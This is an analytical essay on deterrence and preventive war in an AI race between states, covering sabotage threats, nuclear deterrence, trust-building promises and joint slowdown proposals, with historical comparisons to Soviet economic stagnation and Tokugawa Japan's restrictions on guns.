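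Public attitudes are another obstacle, because people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance, and they expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part, the risk of nuclear retaliation. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already at war with the United States, so the attack is weak evidence of what a state would risk in peacetime.

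The least escalatory threats in MAIM are therefore the most believable. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, and they would surely do more if they thought a recursion was near. A threat to launch missiles at a nuclear power is much harder to believe, unless the country making it fears something even worse than retaliation.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

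Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence. To do that, it would have to leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this can happen, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched, disable the systems that control them, or intercept them in flight. Destroying them means finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hitting them all at nearly the same time. If the enemy had 300 weapons and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9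 per cent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one weapon survived. The attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand, so it would not know which figure was right.

The defender can also make the task harder at fairly low cost by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its control systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even a superintelligence cannot predict random movements without information it has no way to get. Fearon cites a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal if AI made them easy to detect in the oceans.

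Missile defence faces similar problems, and even a perfect system would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Enormous economic growth would not change this either. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may therefore win.

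Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that their argument does not depend on any particular weapon. A state with millions of superhuman scientists might keep producing new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and some might be unlike anything people have imagined. Fearon replies that we can no longer compare policies sensibly if we may imagine any ability that physics allows. New weapons also require factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. His argument is most convincing against the idea that a state could disarm a nuclear rival within months of a breakthrough. It is weaker if a state could keep a large lead secret for many years, though that would require its rivals to be remarkably passive.

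Fearon's argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally. Other countries could still lose a conventional war to a state with much better AI, so superintelligence might give one state control over a large part of the world even if he is right. He also thinks that states would build new weapons to restore nuclear deterrence, and that in a crisis each might fear the other was about to strike first.

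Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. A government might attack because it thought its nuclear weapons would soon be useless, even if Fearon is right that they would not be.

### When a nuclear power might attack anyway

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state attacks if the coming shift in power will cost it more than the rising state can pay it beforehand. Nuclear weapons change the result because war can cost more than everything the two states are competing for. Take the earlier example, in which both sides have an even chance of winning, δ is 0.9 and having the whole stake for ever is worth 10. When war cost the declining state 0.2 per period, fighting was worth 3 to it. If nuclear war costs 2 per period, fighting is worth

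(0.5 − 2) / (1 − 0.9) = −15.

A state that waits and later gives up everything gets zero in each later period, which is far better than −15, so no power shift, however large or sudden, can make an attack worthwhile. The same is true whenever c is greater than 1 − p, meaning that the state's losses from war would exceed what it could expect to win.

The model assumes that nothing worse can happen to a state than losing the whole stake. But a state's leaders may fear that a superintelligent enemy, or an AI nobody controlled, would kill them and much of their population. Suppose they expect that outcome to be worth −3 in every later period. Even if they received the whole stake today, waiting would be worth 1 − (0.9 × 3) / 0.1 = −26. Nuclear war, at −15, would then seem better than waiting.

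Leaders in that position would also look for an attack that might not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman suggest cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons. The victim would not want to lose its own cities to avenge some data centres, so the attacker might hope the conflict would remain limited.

Let e be the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear war, which would cost N. If the government waits, it faces domination with probability q, at a cost of D, and an attack would prevent that domination with probability s. Treating the two losses separately, attacking is better when

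eN < qsD.

Suppose N is 100, D is 80, e is 10 per cent and s is 60 per cent. The attack adds an expected loss of 10 and removes an expected loss of 48q, so it makes sense only if the government thinks q, the chance of domination, is above about 21 per cent. If sabotage prevents domination only 20 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 63 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own assumptions that attack is likely enough to make racing self-defeating. People who want the United States to race say that the first state with superintelligence will dominate the others and that governments understand this. If so, q is close to 1 for whoever is losing, and D is almost as large as N. The leader is safe only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, can't see the project or expect to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that the racers' assumptions are true,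 so their argument shows an inconsistency in the case for racing and is not a forecast.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to estimate the danger of war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They examined three ways states might come to attack one another over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

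Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the reasoning behind this. The danger depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker could lose, and whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid a general war. If each belief independently had a 30 per cent chance of taking hold, leaders would hold all three less than 3 per cent of the time.

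So the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Katzke and Futerman take the belief q as given, while Burdette and Demelash ask how likely leaders are to form it. For now the RAND view seems closer to the truth. The best public Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and China has turned away advanced chips. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports indicate Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and see no moment of defeat approaching.

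Beliefs can change faster than weapons, though. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders need to know how powerful AI could become, but convincing them may make them more willing to attack.

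Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM assumes. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would have better cyberweapons and defences, so it could attack with less harm to itself and a better chance of success. At least one American analyst has already argued that Washington should, in extreme circumstances, consider striking Chinese data centres before China develops AGI. An American lead might therefore endanger peace because of what the United States would do to keep it.

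### Making AI projects harder to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, instead of threatening sabotage. Each would also spread out its data centres, protect them and keep spare capacity, so that an attack would be less likely to work and the other government would have less reason to try one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

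MAIM's threat, by contrast, works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic step towards dominance. Which argument is right depends on when the protection begins. A country that disperses its data centres years before anyone is close to superintelligence gives rivals little reason to panic, but if it starts moving them into mountains during a recursion, rivals may decide to attack before it finishes.

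Mazarr's plan also depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and over a long time, with no single decisive step. If he is wrong, protecting data centres would let the leading state complete its project undisturbed. Protection would not make the AI itself safer in either case.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states could not trust such a promise. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered how a state might earn that trust.

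The United States might not need to earn much of China's trust to prevent an attack. A Chinese leader's fear of American domination would depend on how likely it was that AI could make domination possible, that the United States would get such AI, and that it would then use it against China. If the leader puts these chances at 70, 70 and 60 per cent, the overall chance of domination is about 29 per cent, enough to justify an attack if the threshold is 21 per cent. If American promises reduced the last figure to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall just below 20 per cent, and waiting would be better.

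A rival may not believe words alone, so a state may need to send a costly signal, an action whose cost makes the message more believable. For example, mobilising an army is expensive, so it shows that a government takes a dispute seriously. To reassure a rival, a government can make a promise that it would suffer for breaking. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that voters and allies could punish a broken promise.

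The penalty for breaking a promise may seem trivial to a government with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. For example, if the United States would lose 5 units of reputation by breaking a promise not to attack and gain 3 units from attacking, it would keep the promise. If superintelligence raised the gain to 50, the same penalty would no longer deter it, and its allies may no longer be strong enough to punish it. An aggressive government could also behave well for years while it waited to gain that much power.

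Leaders and their aims may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. If each new president had a 20 per cent chance of being willing to exploit overwhelming power, the chance that at least one of five would be willing is about 67 per cent. Chinese officials have watched Washington repeatedly reverse its chip controls, so they have good reason to ask how long any American promise would last.

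A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack, whatever a later president wanted. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Their more speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and AI that degrades automatically. Such guarantees would be the strongest form of restraint if they worked, but some depend on technology that does not exist. Rivals would also need a way to check that nobody had built a second system without the safeguard.

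Some weaker measures could begin now. The United States could limit which officials may use the most powerful systems, or companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules their models follow. But the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two restrictions on Claude, and it would be unlikely to welcome another that protected China.

### Slowing down together

The leading companies have also made a simpler request, that everybody slow down. Dario Amodei urged a joint slowdown in September 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman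 said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. If it improves to one in ten, its perplexity falls to 10. Companies might agree not to go below a certain figure until they had better safeguards. Perplexity is a single number and usually improves steadily as models grow, so it could provide the clear limit that MAIM lacks.

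Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to work on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model a much better hacker or researcher without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The measure could therefore miss the abilities that would alarm a rival government.

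Governments would find it harder to agree than companies, since they would also have to inspect each other's projects. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see many secrets. Anthropic's Mythos supports their point, since it could be as useful to a bank's security staff as to an army's hackers. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different, for example with special hardware.

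Slowing down has its own dangers. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI when nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a slower race would prolong it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments careless about safety. Brundage has the better argument if the slowdown comes with inspections, because these would reduce the uncertainty that Kreps fears. Without inspections, a slowdown might prolong that uncertainty while companies and governments remain careless about safety. An agreement that worked well could also become permanent, a danger better judged from the history of Tokugawa Japan.

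Whether governments want such an agreement depends on what they think winning is worth. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state likes joint restraint best and races only because it fears the other will. Suppose joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 8, racing together 3 and being the only one to hold back 0. Each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do so, and inspections could provide that confidence.

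But if racing alone is worth 12, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's reply to calls for restraint: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he meant it, inspections could assure him that China was keeping an agreement, but this would only make racing alone look easier.

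## The Soviet Union and stagnation under military competition

If two governments are afraid to attack each other and cannot agree to slow down, their competition may go on for decades. The Soviet Union competed with the United States in this way for more than forty years. In the last twenty of those years, its armed forces roughly kept up with America's while its productivity stopped growing. The competition caused some of this stagnation, though probably less than the Soviet government's own investment decisions did.

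### Slow growth and strong armed forces

Until about 1970 the Soviet economy was among the fastest growing in the world. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, uses these estimates of annual growth, in per cent:

| Years | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
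| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Soviet output grew by about 3.1 per cent a year in the 1970s and around 2 per cent a year from 1980 to 1989, then began to fall in 1990. Growth after 1970 came only from using more labour, capital and land. Most of what the country added was capital, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment. Productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra inputs cannot explain, contributed nothing.

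Households gained even less than these figures suggest. A survey of Soviet growth published by RAND (1987) reports that consumption's share of output fell from 64 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1980, because the shares going to investment and defence rose.

The armed forces did much better. The CIA estimated that Soviet military programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, while the United States spent $204 billion. The Soviet Union managed this with an economy only about 60 per cent as large as the American one by devoting about 14 per cent of its output to defence, compared with 7 per cent in the United States. Dollar prices exaggerate the Soviet effort because they value poorly paid conscripts at American wages, but the Soviet Union was still a military superpower.

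A state can carry such a burden for a long time. Suppose its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, but it raises military spending by 3 per cent a year to match a rival whose economy grows at that rate. Military spending that starts at 14 per cent of the state's economy would reach 17 per cent after 20 years and 23 per cent after 50. The increase in any single year is too small to force a change of policy.

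### Why estimates of defence spending differ

*How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) compares estimates of Soviet defence spending in 1980, which range from 2.8 to 17.3 per cent of output. The lowest is the budget that the Soviet government published at the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 7.9 per cent, the same figure that Soviet officials later released. The CIA estimated 15.2 per cent, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency produced the highest estimate.

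The official budget was so low because it covered little beyond the forces' pay and upkeep, while officials recorded weapons purchases and military research as spending on the civilian economy. Outsiders also disagreed about what to include. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, admitted to 9 per cent in 1989, while the Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group, arrived at 23 to 25 per cent by adding items such as pensions and most military research.

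Prices were an even larger source of error. The CIA counted Soviet tanks, ships and aircraft and multiplied each count by the price it thought the Soviet Union paid. In 1976 it raised its estimate of defence's share of the Soviet economy from under 8 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent. The agency had counted the weapons almost correctly but had greatly underestimated their cost. About 90 per cent of the increase in its ruble figures came from new information about prices and costs, according to a history of the CIA's work.

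Other analysts took the total output of the machinery industry, subtracted the known civilian uses and assumed that the armed forces got the rest. This method magnifies small errors in the civilian figure. If factories make 100 machines and civilians appear to get 80, the estimate for the military is 20. If the civilian figure is 5 per cent too high, the military actually gets about 24, a fifth more than the estimate.

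Defence probably took between 10 and 17 per cent of Soviet output, but even an exact figure would be a poor measure of the damage to the economy. When the CIA still put defence below 8 per cent of output, it thought the armed forces took 20 to 30 per cent of all machinery, according to its report *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*. The military took most from the industries that the rest of the economy needed in order to modernise.

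### What military priority meant for civilian industry

Defence ministries had first claim on good steel, reliable components and skilled people. Allen cites research showing that the ministries took most of the technical staff added to research and development in the decade before 1985.

Even favoured civilian projects suffered. In the 1970s and 1980s the government wanted six new pipelines to bring gas from Siberia, and these needed hundreds of large compressors. One civilian factory made a satisfactory 10-megawatt compressor but never a reliable 25-megawatt one. The best large Soviet compressor was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. The country also imported nearly all the wide pipe, because building new mills would have taken too long.

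Secrecy usually kept Soviet military research from helping civilian industry, although the jet engine shows that it could, and defence factories also made nearly all Soviet television sets. An engineer who developed a better alloy for missiles could not publish it or leave to start a company, and an engineer designing tractors in another ministry might never learn that the alloy existed. The civilian economy therefore paid for military research and often had to repeat it.

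Civilian managers had little reason to want new methods, because their bonuses depended on meeting output targets. Suppose a factory has to make 1,000 pumps a year, and installing a better production line would stop work for two months. The factory would make only about 830 pumps that year, and its manager would lose the bonus. If it could then make 1,200 a year, planners would probably raise the target to 1,200, making the manager's job harder. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, complained that managers avoided innovation "as the devil shies away from incense".

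This account, which Allen takes from the economist Joseph Berliner, is incomplete. Soviet cement plants experimented a good deal and became more productive. The incentives were also much the same in the 1950s, when productivity was rising, so they cannot easily explain why it stopped rising around 1970.

Soviet leaders knew the economy was slowing but kept spending on the military. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) explains this by pointing to the leaders' priorities and to a decision-making system that preserved them, and doubts that foreign threats were the main reason. This was a form of lock-in, although Gorbachev showed in the late 1980s that a leader who wanted to reduce the military's claim on resources could do so.

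### Copying IBM and rejecting a national network

Soviet engineers built good computers in the 1950s and 1960s. The BESM-6, designed by Sergei Lebedev and in production from 1968, could carry out about a million operations a second. But different ministries made different machines, and a program written for one usually would not run on another.

IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that could all run the same programs. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to work with its East European allies to copy the design, which would let them use a huge stock of existing software instead of writing their own. Lebedev objected that a copy would always be behind, and other specialists wanted to work with a British manufacturer instead. The first Soviet copies appeared in 1972, two years after IBM announced the System/360's successor.

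Copying suited an economy run by targets because planners could order a machine they knew would work. But it also drew engineers away from original civilian designs, while the armed forces kept ordering original Soviet computers for missile defence.

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, wanted to use computers to run the planned economy. His system, OGAS, would have linked about 20,000 local computer centres to regional ones and to Moscow, so that planners could see what each factory had in stock without waiting for paper reports. He expected it to cost at least 20 billion rubles over 15 years, or about 1.3 billion a year. That was roughly 3 per cent of the CIA's estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970.

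The Politburo, the country's highest political body, considered the plan in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leaders approved only a much reduced version. Ministries then built separate computer systems that mostly could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that officials resisted a shared network because it would have let others see and control what they did.

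The military had already refused to share its computers. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, proposed that civilian planners use military computers when the armed forces did not need them. He lost his post and his Communist Party membership.

OGAS would probably not have saved the economy. Managers could have exaggerated their needs on a computer just as they did on paper, and faster reports would not have given them a reason to innovate. But a civilian network would have created demand for better computers and trained many people to use them. Falling behind in computing eventually worried the armed forces too. In 1983 the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, privately told an American journalist that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution.

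### How much of the slowdown was due to defence?

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995), the best-known attempt to measure the causes of Soviet stagnation, compared the Soviet Union with other countries, allowing for how much each invested in capital and education. On that basis, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. Easterly and Fischer then tested whether defence spending explained the difference. Across countries, growth rose slightly with defence spending at low levels and fell at high ones, and they concluded that defence had "modestly contributed" to the Soviet decline.

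There are theoretical reasons to expect military spending to have a modest effect on growth. Harrison points out that if a government pays for weapons by reducing consumption, people become poorer but investment stays the same, so the economy can keep growing at its old rate from a lower level. If it reduces investment instead, growth slows for some years and then recovers, at least in standard models. Harrison also notes that Gorbachev scaled back military demands before the economy collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the arms race alone caused the collapse.

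But a small effect from total military spending does not rule out a larger one from diverting researchers. Productivity growth fell by 2 percentage points between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Allen calculates that if the Cold War caused this entire fall by diverting researchers, it explains more than half of the slowdown in economic growth. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. According to the economics blog Nintil, Easterly and Fischer found that civilian research grew substantially between 1959 and 1984, though military research may still have taken the best people.

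### Why more capital stopped helping

Easterly and Fischer blamed Soviet stagnation mostly on the difficulty of replacing workers with capital. They fitted a production function, an equation linking output to capital and labour, to annual Soviet figures for 1950 to 1987. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. If each worker needs exactly one shovel, the elasticity is zero, and adding shovels without adding workers does not raise output.

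The usual form is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. With equal weights on capital K and labour L, output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of K × L. The table shows output when labour stays at 1 and capital keeps doubling:

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.4 | Output, σ = 0.75 | Output, σ = 1 |
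|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 2.37 | 2.83 |

With an elasticity of 1, each doubling of capital raises output by 41 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.4, the three doublings raise output by 30, 13 and 5 per cent, and no amount of capital could raise it above 1.59 times its starting level. By Allen's figures, Soviet capital per worker doubled about three times between 1950 and 1985, as in the example.

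Saul (2017) reports in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* that Easterly and Fischer estimated the Soviet elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.37, with productivity growth from other sources almost the same in every decade. On this view, Soviet growth slowed after 1970 because the country ran out of workers to operate its new machines, not because innovation faltered.

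In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) found a mistake in how the equation behind this estimate let technical progress vary between decades. Saul reports that correcting it raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75 and showed technical progress falling steadily, from 2.9 in the 1950s to −0.14 in the 1980s. At an elasticity of 0.75, the three doublings still raise output by 39, 33 and 28 per cent, so capital alone would not have produced such a sharp slowdown.

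In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the correction but again obtained a low elasticity from a modified equation. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare thinks the data are so poor that they tell us almost nothing about the elasticity. That seems the safest reading, because capital grew steadily while technical progress may have been slowing, and an equation can attribute much the same slowdown to either one.

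### Allen's explanation: bad investment

Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion. A model with an elasticity of 0.4 reproduces Soviet income per head to within 10 per cent in 1989. But Japan also raised its investment rate to more than a third of output, and its income per head grew from $1,873 in 1950 to $17,757 in 1989. Soviet income per head started higher, at $2,834, but reached only $7,078. Japanese factories used much the same kinds of machinery, so it is hard to see why Soviet machines should have been much worse at replacing workers.

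Allen attributes the difference to wasteful Soviet investment. Until the 1960s the Soviet Union had millions of underemployed farm workers, and almost any new factory could put some of them to work. Once these people had jobs, the country needed to close old factories and move their workers to better ones. Instead, planners spent heavily on modernising old plants, even though adding steel capacity there cost 55 per cent more than at a new site. They also insisted on producing nearly every raw material at home, which meant mining in remote parts of Siberia as older deposits ran out.

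In the Soviet coal industry, for example, capital grew by 62 per cent and the workforce by a quarter between 1975 and 1985, but output grew by only 4 per cent. An economist who fits an equation to such figures will conclude that capital cannot replace labour, when in fact the capital achieved very little.

More recent research mostly supports Allen. Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, measures separately how efficiently the Soviet Union used labour and capital. Labour efficiency improved strongly for most of the post-war period, but capital efficiency fell, mainly because of buildings and other structures. Kukić suspects that many of these were unfinished and stood idle, partly for lack of workers. That would partly support Easterly and Fischer too, because their low elasticity of substitution implies that extra capital adds little output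 when workers are scarce.

Allen also blames the Cold War for part of the same fall in productivity. The evidence for bad investment is stronger, because productivity fell most in coal, oil and steel, where the government invested wastefully. Giving the military priority kept good engineers and equipment away from those industries, which made the waste harder to correct.

### The same question about AI

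Some economists expect AI to meet a similar limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. For instance, AI might design a thousand promising drugs a year while hospitals can test only ten. If AI takes the place of capital in the CES example, and everything AI cannot do takes the place of labour, even unlimited AI would raise output by only 59 per cent, assuming equal weights and an elasticity of 0.4.

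That ceiling depends heavily on how much AI cannot do. If the remaining human and physical inputs had a weight of 10 per cent instead of 50, output could rise to 4.6 times its starting level, enough for about 5 per cent growth a year over 30 years. If AI could run factories that built more robots and factories, few of these inputs would stay fixed, whereas the Soviet Union had no such way to add workers.

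The limit might also apply to AI research, which needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. As in the Soviet case, the result depended on the form of the equation. The two were good substitutes in one version and poor substitutes in another that accounted for the growing size of the best AI models.

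Allen's explanation points to a different risk, that misdirected investment may yield little even where AI could replace a great deal of labour. A data centre that waits years for a power connection adds to the capital stock but produces nothing in the meantime, like an unfinished Soviet factory.

### When military demand helped innovation

American experience shows that military demand does not have to hold back civilian technology. In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. It paid about $50 for each, more than almost any civilian customer would have paid. Manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by filling these orders. By 1968 the average chip cost about $2.30, and customers other than the government bought nearly two thirds of the chips sold.

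The internet began in a similar way. In 1969, a year before the Politburo scaled back Glushkov's plan, the Pentagon's research agency linked computers at four research sites. The researchers published the network's technical rules, so any university or company could build equipment that worked with it. Nobody had to approve a design for the whole country, and the first version cost very little.

Around 1960 the military funded about half of all American research and development, so the size of its share does not explain the contrast well. But American companies could use what they learned from military work in products they sold to civilians, engineers could change jobs or start their own firms, and customers who disliked one supplier could try another.

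Secrecy did harm in the West too. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, in the early 1970s. The agency kept it secret until 1997, so the world learned it from American academics who discovered it independently and published it in 1976. A country could also build a successful chip industry without large military orders. Japan spent only about 1 per cent of its output on defence, and by the late 1980s it made around half of the world's chips.

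Military demand therefore seems to help most when a technology is new, has few civilian buyers and can spread to civilian uses. It does more harm when it keeps taking scarce people and equipment that civilian industry could use. Advanced AI has so far been closer to the American pattern, since companies develop it mainly for civilian customers. A government that classified the best models and reserved most advanced chips for its armed forces would move AI towards the Soviet pattern.

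## Tokugawa Japan and technical standstill without rivals

Unlike the Soviet Union, which stagnated while competing with a strong rival, Japan had hardly any rivals between the early seventeenth century and 1853, when American warships arrived near its capital. Most Japanese lived in peace for over two hundred years, and later in that period they slowly grew richer. But Japan's weapons barely improved, and the Tokugawa family ruled throughout. If one state won the AI race outright, or if all states agreed to stop racing, the world might get a similar peace, along with similar technical stagnation and entrenched rule.

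### Guns before and after unification

For more than a century before 1600, Japan's regional lords fought one another for land. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 per cent of its forces. In 1600 one northern family, the Date, fielded 1,200 gunners in an army of fewer than 2,700. A lord who ignored the new weapon would probably have lost his land to a neighbour who adopted it.

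Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of these wars in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. The lords kept their own domains and soldiers, so his government, the shogunate, had to make sure they did not rearm. In 1607 it took control of the gunsmiths at Nagahama, one of the main centres of production. The gunsmiths could not work in other provinces, reveal their methods or sell guns without informing the government. Officials later paid them a stipend even if they made nothing, so that they would not need to sell guns secretly.

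The shogunate also made the lords spend much of their time in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns entering the city and women leaving it. Paying for the travel and second households left the lords less money for soldiers. By 1641 the shogunate had restricted the building of ocean-going ships and confined European trade to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki, though it still allowed trade with China and Korea.

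Gunmaking continued after the wars ended. Output in the city of Sakai rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 a year in the 1660s, partly because farmers wanted guns to keep deer and boar off their crops. It then fell to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700, as the shogunate extended its licensing rules from the region around Edo to the whole country.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. The story may have appealed to readers who hoped that governments could give up nuclear weapons. Enomoto (2018) writes in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s.

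The best evidence against Perrin comes from local gun counts. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors owned only 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns for hunting in 1745, and by 1836 they had 586. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

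The Japanese largely gave up shooting at each other. Enomoto describes an informal understanding under which villagers and their lords did not fire on each other during protests. Severe punishments also helped. An ordinance of 1610 made death the penalty for everyone in a village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water.

Perrin was closer to the truth about gun design. Galindo García (2026) explains in *Tools and regalia* that guns became farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for the ruling class. Neither group had much use for a better weapon. The Japanese had known since 1643 about the flintlock, which fires with a spark instead of a burning cord. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. Most European armies had adopted it by then, but in Japan it remained a curiosity.

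Historians still disagree about whether peace or policy stopped the improvement of guns. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate ended it deliberately. The timing partly supports this, since gun production grew for decades after the wars and dropped most sharply after new restrictions. But the shogunate could enforce such restrictions only because no lord was strong enough to defy them. It had no reason to improve guns itself during peacetime, and because it feared the lords, it had reason to stop anyone else from doing so.

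### The gap that Perry revealed

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry anchored near Edo with four American warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The ships' guns could fire explosive shells much farther than most of the old cannon on shore could shoot. Perry returned with a larger squadron early in 1854, and the shogunate signed, without fighting, a treaty that opened two ports.

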